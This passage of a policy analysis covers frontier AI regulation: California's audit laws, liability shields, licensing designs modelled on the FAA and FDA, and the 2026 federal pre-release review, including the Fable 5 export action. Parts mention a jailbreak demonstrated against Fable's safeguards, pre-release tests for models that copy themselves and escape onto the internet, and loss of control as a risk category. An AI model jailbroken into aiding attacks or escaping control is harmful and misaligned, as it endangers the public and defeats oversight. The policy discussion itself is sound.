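If the hospital's patients sued under the new law, the developer could show the jury that an auditor had checked its model. The patients could reply that the developer had skipped the tests, or that the auditor had examined the wrong things. The jury would decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do much the same, so the law mostly confirms existing practice.

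The sentence about lawsuits applies to audits that follow a standard "identified under this chapter", but the agency no longer has to write safety standards. The working groups will help identify some, and courts may have to decide which of these count. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that opposed the final bill, said the lack of a definition for such standards would create uncertainty in litigation.

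The other uncertainty is whether skipping an audit could count against a developer. The law does not make a developer liable solely for failing to follow a standard. But the patients might present the missing audit alongside other evidence of carelessness, especially if most of the developer's competitors had hired IVOs. The Business Software Alliance warned that voluntary audits could become an expectation in practice.

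If that happened, developers would seek audits because they feared lawsuits, almost the reverse of the March 2025 version, in which a certificate would have protected them from lawsuits. Mueller and Yoo's plan for voluntary standards also relies on fear of lawsuits. Whether that fear would be strong enough depends on how often plaintiffs win such cases, and no jury has yet heard one involving an IVO.

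### AB 1405, the companion law

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The registry covers AI auditors in general, whereas SB 813 identifies those with the expertise to assess a model's risks. Both bills assumed that California needed qualified auditors before it could require audits. For part of the summer of 2026, SB 813 included a provision that it would take effect only if AB 1405 became law, but the final version dropped that condition.

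California legislators had repeatedly proposed compulsory audits and then removed them. An earlier version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI transparency, would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Business groups opposing an earlier version of AB 1405 had said that AI auditing barely existed and lacked standard procedures and rules for auditors' conduct. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded from such remarks that the main obstacle was the lack of a system for deciding who could audit and how.

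The two laws begin to build that system, so a future legislature could require audits more easily. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step toward a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement but called the California laws a step in the right direction.

### Senator Lummis's RISE Act

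In June 2025, US Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a narrower shield that did not need private certifiers. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would protect AI developers from liability for a product's errors when professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use the product to serve clients. Congress has not passed it.

To qualify for this safe harbor, a developer would have to publish a description of how it trained and tested the model, along with the main instructions that shape the model's behavior. It would also have to tell professionals about known weaknesses and update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new type of failure. A developer that acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct would lose the protection.

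The RISE Act would not protect the developer in the hospital attack, because a criminal is not a professional serving a client. If a doctor at the hospital instead asked a model for a drug dose and the wrong answer killed a patient, the family could not sue a developer that had made the required disclosures, but it could still sue the doctor. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, a certificate would apparently have protected both the developer and the doctor.

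A court could more easily check whether a developer had published its documents than whether a private body's standards were good enough. But a developer could qualify for protection by describing a dangerous weakness without fixing it. Lummis's approach relies on the doctor to read the warnings and notice the error. If a reasonably careful doctor would have missed it too, the family would probably have nobody to sue.

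## What would licensing of frontier models involve?

Licensing would take the decision to release a model away from its developer. SB 813 leaves that decision with the developer, which can still release its model if it ignores the bill or if its audit goes badly.

### The parts of a licensing system

*Certified Safe* (2024) gives a detailed design, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. Suppose the model in the hospital case had to go through such a system.

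A licensing law first has to define which few models need a license. Most proposals count the floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, used to train a model. *Certified Safe* gives 10²⁶ FLOP as an example. Developers know roughly how much computing power they will use before training starts, so they can tell whether they will need a license. But the threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it on a common benchmark. A model capable of attacking hospitals might eventually fall below the threshold. A threshold based on abilities would avoid this problem, but someone would have to test each model to find out whether the law covered it.

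If the hospital model was above the threshold, the developer would apply for permission before training it. The application would describe the model, its expected abilities and the security measures against theft. During training, the agency would draw up a list of requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. One requirement might be that skilled attackers with ordinary accounts cannot use the model to break into a simulated hospital network. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the agency would check the results.

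The agency then needs a standard for passing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) sorts models into four groups. A developer could freely release a model with no severe risks. If the evidence was unclear, the developer would have to watch for new dangers, perhaps for 12 months. If the model was dangerous in some uses and safe in others, the developer would need strong safeguards, such as checking its customers' identities. If no safeguard could reliably control a severe risk, the developer should not release the model. The hospital model probably belongs in the third group, because people who defend hospitals would want to use the same hacking abilities.

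A licensing agency could set a stricter standard than a court. In the earlier example, a court would not have required the $30 million of extra safeguards that cut the chance of the attack from 0.5% to 0.1%. An agency that refused every model with a risk above 0.2% would require them, which looks wasteful for a $2 billion attack. But before allowing release, the agency could also require the $200 million safeguard against the $10 trillion catastrophe, even though the developer had no financial reason to buy it.

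A developer whose model failed could fix it and apply again, or challenge the decision in court. Under general American administrative law, a judge would usually ask whether the agency had a reasonable basis for its decision, not whether it had estimated the risk correctly. The appeal would have to be quick, because a model can become obsolete before an ordinary lawsuit ends.

After release, the developer would still have to follow safety instructions and monitor the model, and the agency could order a recall, much as the FAA grounded Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft in early 2024 until inspectors had checked them. If the developer noticed criminals using its model to study hospital networks, the agency could make the developer tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model before an attack.

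### From Altman's testimony to the 2025 bill

At a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke the licenses. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as a test of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman thought a threshold based on computing power would be easiest to apply but preferred one based on abilities. He wanted licenses for much more powerful systems that might come later, not for the models that existed then. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, suggested a safety review like the one for new drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM saw no need for a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

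Anderljung and colleagues worked out the idea in more detail that July, but more cautiously. They thought a license would be too heavy a burden for the AI systems of 2023 and should not be required until there was evidence that models could cause large-scale harm. They also warned that rules written too early might be hard to change, and that an agency without enough expertise could come under the industry's influence.

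In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed licensing developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Their one-page outline, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023, reproduced in the policy database AGORA), called for an independent body to audit applicants. A license would depend on testing before release, risk management and incident reporting.

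Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 Altman was asking the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". That September, Hawley and Blumenthal also proposed something milder, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP to join a Department of Energy testing program and give the department whatever it requested, including the model itself. A developer that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no passing standard, so a developer could cooperate fully, do badly on every test and still release its model. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, which might include licensing. It could also propose a new threshold, but only Congress could enact it, so the threshold might stay at 10²⁶ FLOP long after it was outdated.

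### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's (2026) Advanced AI Framework, published in June, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It deals with four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

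Developers would test their models for these risks and publish summaries of the results. Each would also have to hire an independent evaluator to read its unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and publish an opinion. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. The researchers did something similar with auditors in Gujarat.

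Anthropic leaves open how much power the government should have over releases. In the option it describes most fully, an agency could act if the developer had not published the required documents, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or got too little time or access. The agency could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could fine the developer, bar it from releasing further covered models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

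The hospital attack might not count as a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends defining one in line with California's SB 53, as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. An attack that killed 20 patients and caused less than $1 billion of damage would not qualify, however careless the developer had been.

Anthropic also suggests ways to limit the agency's power. The agency might have to sue and let a court decide, with temporary orders available in emergencies. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge its decisions in a fast court process. It might also be allowed to intervene only over the listed violations, rather than on its own view of the risk.

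This last limit would make political favoritism harder, but the agency could do nothing if intelligence officials learned that a foreign group could get around the hospital model's safeguards and the evaluator had missed this. The problem would be smaller if a government agency did the evaluation itself, which Anthropic considers ideal.

Anthropic's main option is also not quite a license. The developer of the hospital model could apparently release it without prior approval, and the agency would step in if the published assessments revealed a violation. By contrast, the FAA must approve a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Amodei asks for something closer to the FAA's system in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that accompanied the framework. A qualified third party would have to test the most powerful models, and the government could block or reverse a release.

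### Why OpenAI's blueprint is not a license

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before Anthropic's framework, would give the government a weaker role. The most capable models would have to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, before public release. CAISI would examine each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but it would have no power to "approve or block deployments." The developer would publish the findings, explain its response and decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, for instance because it was short of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. The requirement would start only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity.

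| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer and an independent evaluator | CAISI, before public release |
| If the tests reveal a serious danger | An agency may seek fines, a ban on further releases or limits on models in use | CAISI recommends safeguards and the developer decides |
| If the evaluation is not finished | The agency may treat this as a violation | After the deadline, the developer may release the model |
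| Models used only inside the company | Risk reports every six months cover the substantially riskier ones | Outside assessors check highly capable ones periodically |

The evaluation is not a license, because no official could stop a release. If CAISI found that anyone could use the hospital model to disable a hospital, the developer could publish that finding and release the model the same day. In a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, compares the evaluation to a well-funded government red team with a disclosure requirement. Khan points out that the deadline weakens the system most when CAISI is overloaded, and suggests giving CAISI a limited extension.

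The evaluation would still give developers some reason to be careful. Customers might avoid a model that CAISI had criticized. The hospital's patients would also have much better evidence for a negligence suit, because the developer could hardly call the attack unforeseeable after a government agency had warned about it in writing. OpenAI's plan therefore depends on publicity and lawsuits, and lawsuits are least effective against catastrophes that no company could pay for. Khan considers this the weakest point in the design, though she accepts that there is value in not having a single government censor decide what companies may release.

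### Are drugs and aircraft good models?

Drug regulation offers a precedent for OpenAI's deadline. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common strep drug after checking only its flavor, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by making companies submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but a company could start selling if the agency did not object within 60 days. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold. *Certified Safe* compares AI in 2024 to drugs just before the 1937 disaster. OpenAI's blueprint is weaker than even the 1938 law, which let the FDA refuse a drug within the 60 days.

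An AI model is harder to test than a drug, though. A drug has a known formula, but a model's behavior changes when somebody retrains it, tricks it or connects it to other systems, as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) explains. Volunteers in a drug trial also don't try to make the drug dangerous, whereas the hospital attacker would spend days trying to defeat the model's safeguards.

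Licensing frontier models would also have to be faster than approving drugs. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he wants the FDA to speed up so that patients can benefit from AI's discoveries. A review that long would in effect ban frontier models. Supporters of licensing want a regulator with the FDA's power to refuse approval but a shorter review.

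*Certified Safe* finds the comparison with aircraft closer, because AI developers, like aircraft makers, build an expensive prototype that an agency can test before the public uses it. It counted only two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 until its publication in 2024. (In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, but a flaw in the airliner's design did not cause the crash.) The FAA developed its safety requirements over decades, partly by investigating crashes. An AI agency would start without such requirements, and nobody wants it to depend on accidents to develop them.

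The FAA also relies heavily on the companies it regulates. It lets manufacturers do part of the certification work, and some Boeing employees represented the FAA during the approval of the 737 MAX. The two crashes that followed killed 346 people (Krisher, 2020, *Panel blasts Boeing, FAA for 'horrific culmination' of failures*). Business Jet Traveler reports that one of these representatives had raised a concern inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass it on to the FAA. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) blamed Boeing's engineers and managers, but also "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA."

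Not everyone concluded that the FAA should stop delegating. A committee set up by the transportation secretary warned that radical changes could endanger the safety record of recent decades, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. That is a fair point about aviation, where the FAA has long experience of its own, but an AI agency would start with much less. Both *Certified Safe* and Anthropic would still have developers run many of the tests, so a license might show only that the developer had reported good results. The law could make the company's testers report their concerns directly to the agency, which could also repeat some of the tests itself.

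### Would a "DMV for AI" help China?

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said in August 2026 that Amodei's plan would create "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driver's licenses and are notorious for long lines. He argued that models would queue for approval and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same limits. Jeremy Kahn (2026), *Fortune*'s AI editor, describes the dispute in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*

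Queues can form even if each test is quick. In an invented example, an agency has three teams, each review takes one team a month, and developers submit 48 models a year. The teams can review only 36, so after a year 12 models are waiting and a new applicant must wait four months for its review to start. Under OpenAI's rule nobody would wait beyond the deadline, but developers might release up to a quarter of the models without a finished review. The agency could shorten the queue by reviewing a new version only when it was much more capable than the last one or had weaker safeguards.

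Kahn replies to Sacks that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content. But a labeling rule does not delay a new model's release, so this hardly answers the point about delay. Kahn also notes that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear materials, which at least shows that a country can have safety rules without losing a technological race.

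A better reply to Sacks is that requiring a license to release a model would delay customers more than research. During a month's review, the developer could still use the model to write code and help build its successor. The developer would lose revenue, though, and a much longer delay might leave it with less money for research. How well this reply answers Sacks therefore depends largely on how long reviews would take.

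### Would licensing protect the leading companies?

Sacks also accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Amodei answers that the company tries to write proposals that slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. Its framework does exempt small companies through its revenue and spending thresholds.

But an exempt company that grows will eventually cross those thresholds. Khan describes the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan as a tollbooth that a startup would meet just as it tried to reach the frontier. If compliance cost $20 million a year (also an invented figure), it would take 2% of a $1 billion research budget but only 0.1% of a $20 billion one.

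The cost of training a frontier model already keeps most companies out, and adding 2% to it probably would not change who can compete. Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. A bigger danger is that the agency would learn from the leading companies how to test models, and then write tests that suited those companies' methods. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidizing smaller developers, using independent experts, and requiring a waiting period before former officials can work for the companies they regulated.

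### Are the tests good enough?

An agency can't fairly refuse a license without a reliable test, and in 2023 Anderljung and colleagues found no comprehensive set of tests for dangerous abilities. By 2026 some dangers had better tests than others. Just Security argues that hacking is the easiest to test, because a model either exploits a security flaw or it doesn't. Tests for help with biological weapons are more contested. Khan finds no accepted way to measure loss of control or how far AI systems can improve themselves.

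A license could therefore address dangers like the hospital attack soonest, but the agency would also have to test the safeguards. If testers try 3,000 times to get past the safeguards and fail every time, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts would succeed. A criminal who made 10,000 attempts might still succeed up to ten times on average. To lower that limit to one, the testers would need 30,000 failures in a row, and even then they would have learned little about tricks nobody had thought to try.

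A legislature could begin with hacking and add other risks as the tests improved. Until then, the license would not cover loss of control, the danger that worries many safety advocates most.

### Open-weight models

A recall works only if the developer still controls the model. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy and try to remove the safeguards. In 1937 the FDA retrieved the remaining 234 gallons of the poisonous drug, but no agency could collect every copy of a published model. Even limited sharing can lead to public release. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who had applied for access, and within a week people had posted them on public websites.

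An agency would have to treat publishing a model's weights as permanent and ask for stronger evidence of safety before allowing it. Kahn quotes Amodei as wanting rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their specific risks, but a strict standard might rule out the most capable open-weight models.

American licensing would also do little about weights that a foreign developer published abroad. OpenAI has proposed barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognized safety evaluation. That would help protect government computers but would not stop a criminal from downloading a foreign model and using it to attack a hospital.

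### Models used only inside the company

The July 2026 break-ins happened during tests, so a license that covered only releases would not have applied to them. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill has this gap, because it defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access to the model. Letting the developer keep using a model during review makes a license less of a handicap in a race with China, but it also leaves these risks uncontrolled.

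Anderljung and colleagues suggested a second license, for development, partly because thieves can steal a model before release and companies often use models internally before releasing them. Regulation at this stage has precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can fly them, and most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government and accept inspections.

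Under a development license, an agency could have made OpenAI prove that its test environment was isolated before it switched off its models' safeguards. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI could decide by itself when to resume, but with a license it might have needed the agency's consent.

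Anthropic and OpenAI propose reports and outside assessments of internal models instead. The government would know more than it does now, but a developer could train, use and replace a model in the six months between Anthropic's risk reports.

A development license would be harder to enforce than a release license, because outsiders can't easily see what a company does with its own models. *Certified Safe* treats secret internal use as a major challenge and recommends better tracking of computing power and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Tracking might reveal a large unauthorized training run, but it would be less likely to reveal the use of a finished model, which could look much like the company's ordinary work.

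## What has the federal pre-release review of 2026 shown?

Congress has not passed a licensing law for frontier models, but in June 2026 the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay a release. These cases are the closest the United States has come to trying licensing, though no statute set a standard for approval or a way to appeal.

### The order of June 2

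In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It let only selected partners use the model. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, the White House economist Kevin Hassett then suggested approving AI models the way the FDA approves drugs. President Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 that would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, but he pulled it at the last minute amid opposition from technology executives. The version he signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days.

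Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. The developer of a covered model can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not authorize compulsory licensing and gives no one the right to enforce it in court.

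The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not to the public. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have exclusive access to the model, and it sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that some models might therefore never reach the public.

Trump cited no AI statute, and a voluntary program hardly needs one. The Just Security essay argues that courts would quickly have blocked a compulsory program without a statute behind it. CSIS expected the order to change little, because most leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. But Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, noted that the order did not specify what would happen to a developer that declined.

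### The action against Anthropic

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. The two are versions of one underlying model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for customers by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and a much smaller group of users. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both for everyone.

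*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, reports David Sacks's account of the government's reasons. A partner that both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards) that Sacks said could make a cyber weapon operable. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said it turned to export controls only after the company refused.

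Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much less serious problem. The company had seen the jailbreak used to find a few minor, already known security flaws, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so a rule against them would stop almost all frontier releases.

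The disagreement is mostly about what the demonstration proved. If the jailbreak unlocked only what GPT-5.5 already did for anyone who asked, withdrawing Fable protected nobody. But if it would also have worked on much harder targets, the comparison with GPT-5.5 is irrelevant. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true, because the letter gave no details and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence.

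### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Regulations under this law let it privately inform a company by letter that it needs a license to export something, with immediate effect. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to control semiconductor sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

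If a company in San Francisco gives controlled technology to a German engineer in its own office, the regulations treat this as an export to Germany. Lawyers call it a deemed export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this rule covers people who merely use a model. A deemed export requires the company to release technology, but a Fable user only types a question and gets an answer, without seeing the model's weights or code. In 2016 the department said that potential access to technology is not a release. The department also cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

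The department could reply that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the first model's answers, which is called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the deemed export rule doesn't cover that version.

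Rozenshtein, who wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, found the legal authority plausible. He thought it was strongest for the weights and much less clear for remote use. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover such access. The department therefore probably had stronger authority over Anthropic's foreign employees who handled the weights than over its customers.

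Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the controls in late June, telling Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). He withdrew them completely on June 30, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that access returned the next day. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic made several commitments, including to look for security problems and deal with them proactively.

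### The limits on GPT-5.6

The Anthropic action was a recall, since the public already had Fable. OpenAI's next model gave the government its first chance to intervene before a launch. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, citing security concerns, had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. The offices were still building the system for testing such models.

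OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 but instead gave it to around 20 companies on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved these companies, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. A government that approves a developer's customers is much closer to licensing than one that only knows who they are. OpenAI also said this sort of process should not become "the long-term default", according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*.

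The administration agreed to a broad release on July 8. Later that month, two people told CNBC that officials had begun dictating which companies got early access to new models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's story.

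### A framework that the public can't read

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they met the August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

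One provision did become public. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that nothing in the framework restricts open models once developers have released them. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that this could help Chinese open-source companies. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy replied that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models, and that restrictions on using them are a separate issue.

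Secrecy may also hurt smaller American developers. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the large companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. A company that knows the threshold can plan its tests and launch date around it, but others may not know whether the rules cover their models. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that it was also unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute might lose its chance to test American models before release.

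### Is this licensing?

| Date in 2026 | What the government did | Legal basis | Could the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Invited developers to share models before release | The president's general authority | Yes |
| June 12 | Required an export license for foreigners to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The 2018 export control law, in a new interpretation | Not without breaking the order or winning in court |
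| June 25 | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | None needed for a request | Yes, but it might then face an order like Anthropic's |
| August | Finished the secret framework | The June 2 order | Apparently yes |

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, although no single step did. Its reason is that the administration now sets the standards, decides who gets early access and controls when a company can release a model to the public. On this view, the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, so OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary in name only.

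Adam Conner wrote both this analysis and the October article in Lawfare, so they count as one opinion. But people with quite different politics agree with him. Dean Ball, who opposes government licensing, argued when Trump signed the order that it would lead to compulsory approval. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he considered himself proved right. The technology journalist Timothy Lee reached a similar conclusion in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026).

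The description fits the Anthropic case best. For 18 days the company needed a license, though it was an export license, not a safety one. Whether the description fits the GPT-5.6 case depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. The administration might have done nothing, but OpenAI had just watched its main competitor lose its two best models and had little reason to test that. CSIS judged the order light-touch before either case, and that view now looks too relaxed.

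### What the two cases suggest about licensing

Neither delay was long. Anthropic's customers had Fable back in under three weeks, and OpenAI got permission for a broad release 12 days after its limited preview. This is weak evidence against Sacks's prediction that licensing would leave models waiting in a long queue, because officials were giving two companies their full attention rather than handling dozens of applications a year. In *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center also doubts that 30 days is long enough for testers and a developer to agree on how serious a flaw is and fix it. It is unclear what happens if the time runs out first.

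The government could act quickly partly because it had no rules to follow. Ball complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval. Anthropic had worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, but this did not protect the company afterward. A developer that can't learn the standard in advance can't know which precautions to take, so this kind of approval offers poor guidance on how to make a model safer.

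Discretion also makes favoritism hard to rule out. In February, the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting its models' use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to apply them to other models with similar hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the real aim was to punish Anthropic.

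The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes that less likely, since the administration had no comparable feud with OpenAI. But Anthropic got an order rather than a request. Sacks would say this was because Anthropic had already refused a request, while a critic would say officials were harsher with a company they disliked. Outsiders have no good way to settle the argument because there is no published standard against which to compare the two decisions.

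Choosing trusted partners creates a similar opportunity. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. No one has reported anything like this. But according to Just Security's essay on the order, a law firm had already begun advising companies to approach the agencies and position themselves to become trusted partners.

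A developer that thinks a decision is wrong has few ways to challenge it. The June 2 order gives developers no enforceable rights. The 2018 export law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules for challenging an agency in court, though a company can still argue that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic complied with the letter and negotiated with the department that issued it. Legion Legaltech, another company, sued on June 23, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left a court much less to decide. OpenAI received only a request, so it had no formal decision to appeal.

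The cases provide very little evidence about whether licensing makes people safer. Nobody can count the attacks that Fable would have helped with during those 18 days. The June order covers only hacking, so it provides no experience with biological weapons or loss of control. Like a license that covers only releases, the order would not have stopped the July break-ins.

### Would a statute have prevented the problems?

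Many critics of the June actions want Congress to create a proper system, not to abolish the power to block a model. Anthropic, one of these critics, called on June 12 for a fair and transparent process set by statute. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards. Conner would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Another article in Just Security praises the order for creating a government test of dangerous hacking ability, and its main objection is that the review is voluntary.

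Others think the approval power itself is the danger. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that when a developer needs government approval before it can earn revenue from a model, the government can demand concessions in return. These might begin with safety and later extend to what a model may output. A statute could limit this by listing the only grounds for refusal, as Anthropic's framework suggests, but officials who wanted a concession could still interpret those grounds broadly. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes building free speech protections into any licensing of weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

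The R Street Institute, another free-market group, makes a narrower objection to export controls on a model people use over the internet. Users can easily disguise their location, and nothing in the directive stopped an American from passing Fable's answers to a foreigner. This is a good argument against the June 12 letter, but it doesn't apply to a license that depends on a model's safeguards rather than its users' nationality.

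The June cases can't show which group is right, because nobody has tried a statutory system. But they do show that the government can block a model without a licensing law. Ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement, his administration imposed one under a law Congress passed in 2018, before frontier models existed. A new licensing statute would not remove that older power unless Congress also limited it. Conner therefore wants disclosure and judicial review for any restriction on a model, whichever law the government uses.

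## Which institutions have the knowledge and speed to judge frontier AI?

The Commerce Department could act quickly against Fable because it skipped the steps that usually slow a government down, such as publishing a standard and hearing objections. A permanent licensing agency, a private standards body or a court would have to take similar steps while developers kept releasing new models.

### The pacing problem

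Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses the term "pacing problem" for the growing gap between new technology and the law that governs it. In 2011 he attributed the gap to laws that tend to describe the technology of their time, and to legislatures, agencies and courts that have become slower to adapt. For many new technologies he favors "soft law", meaning standards and codes that are not legally binding. Supporters of private certification make a similar argument.

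Faster lawmaking would solve only part of the problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, when society doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of Collingridge's examples, a British commission in the early 1900s thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

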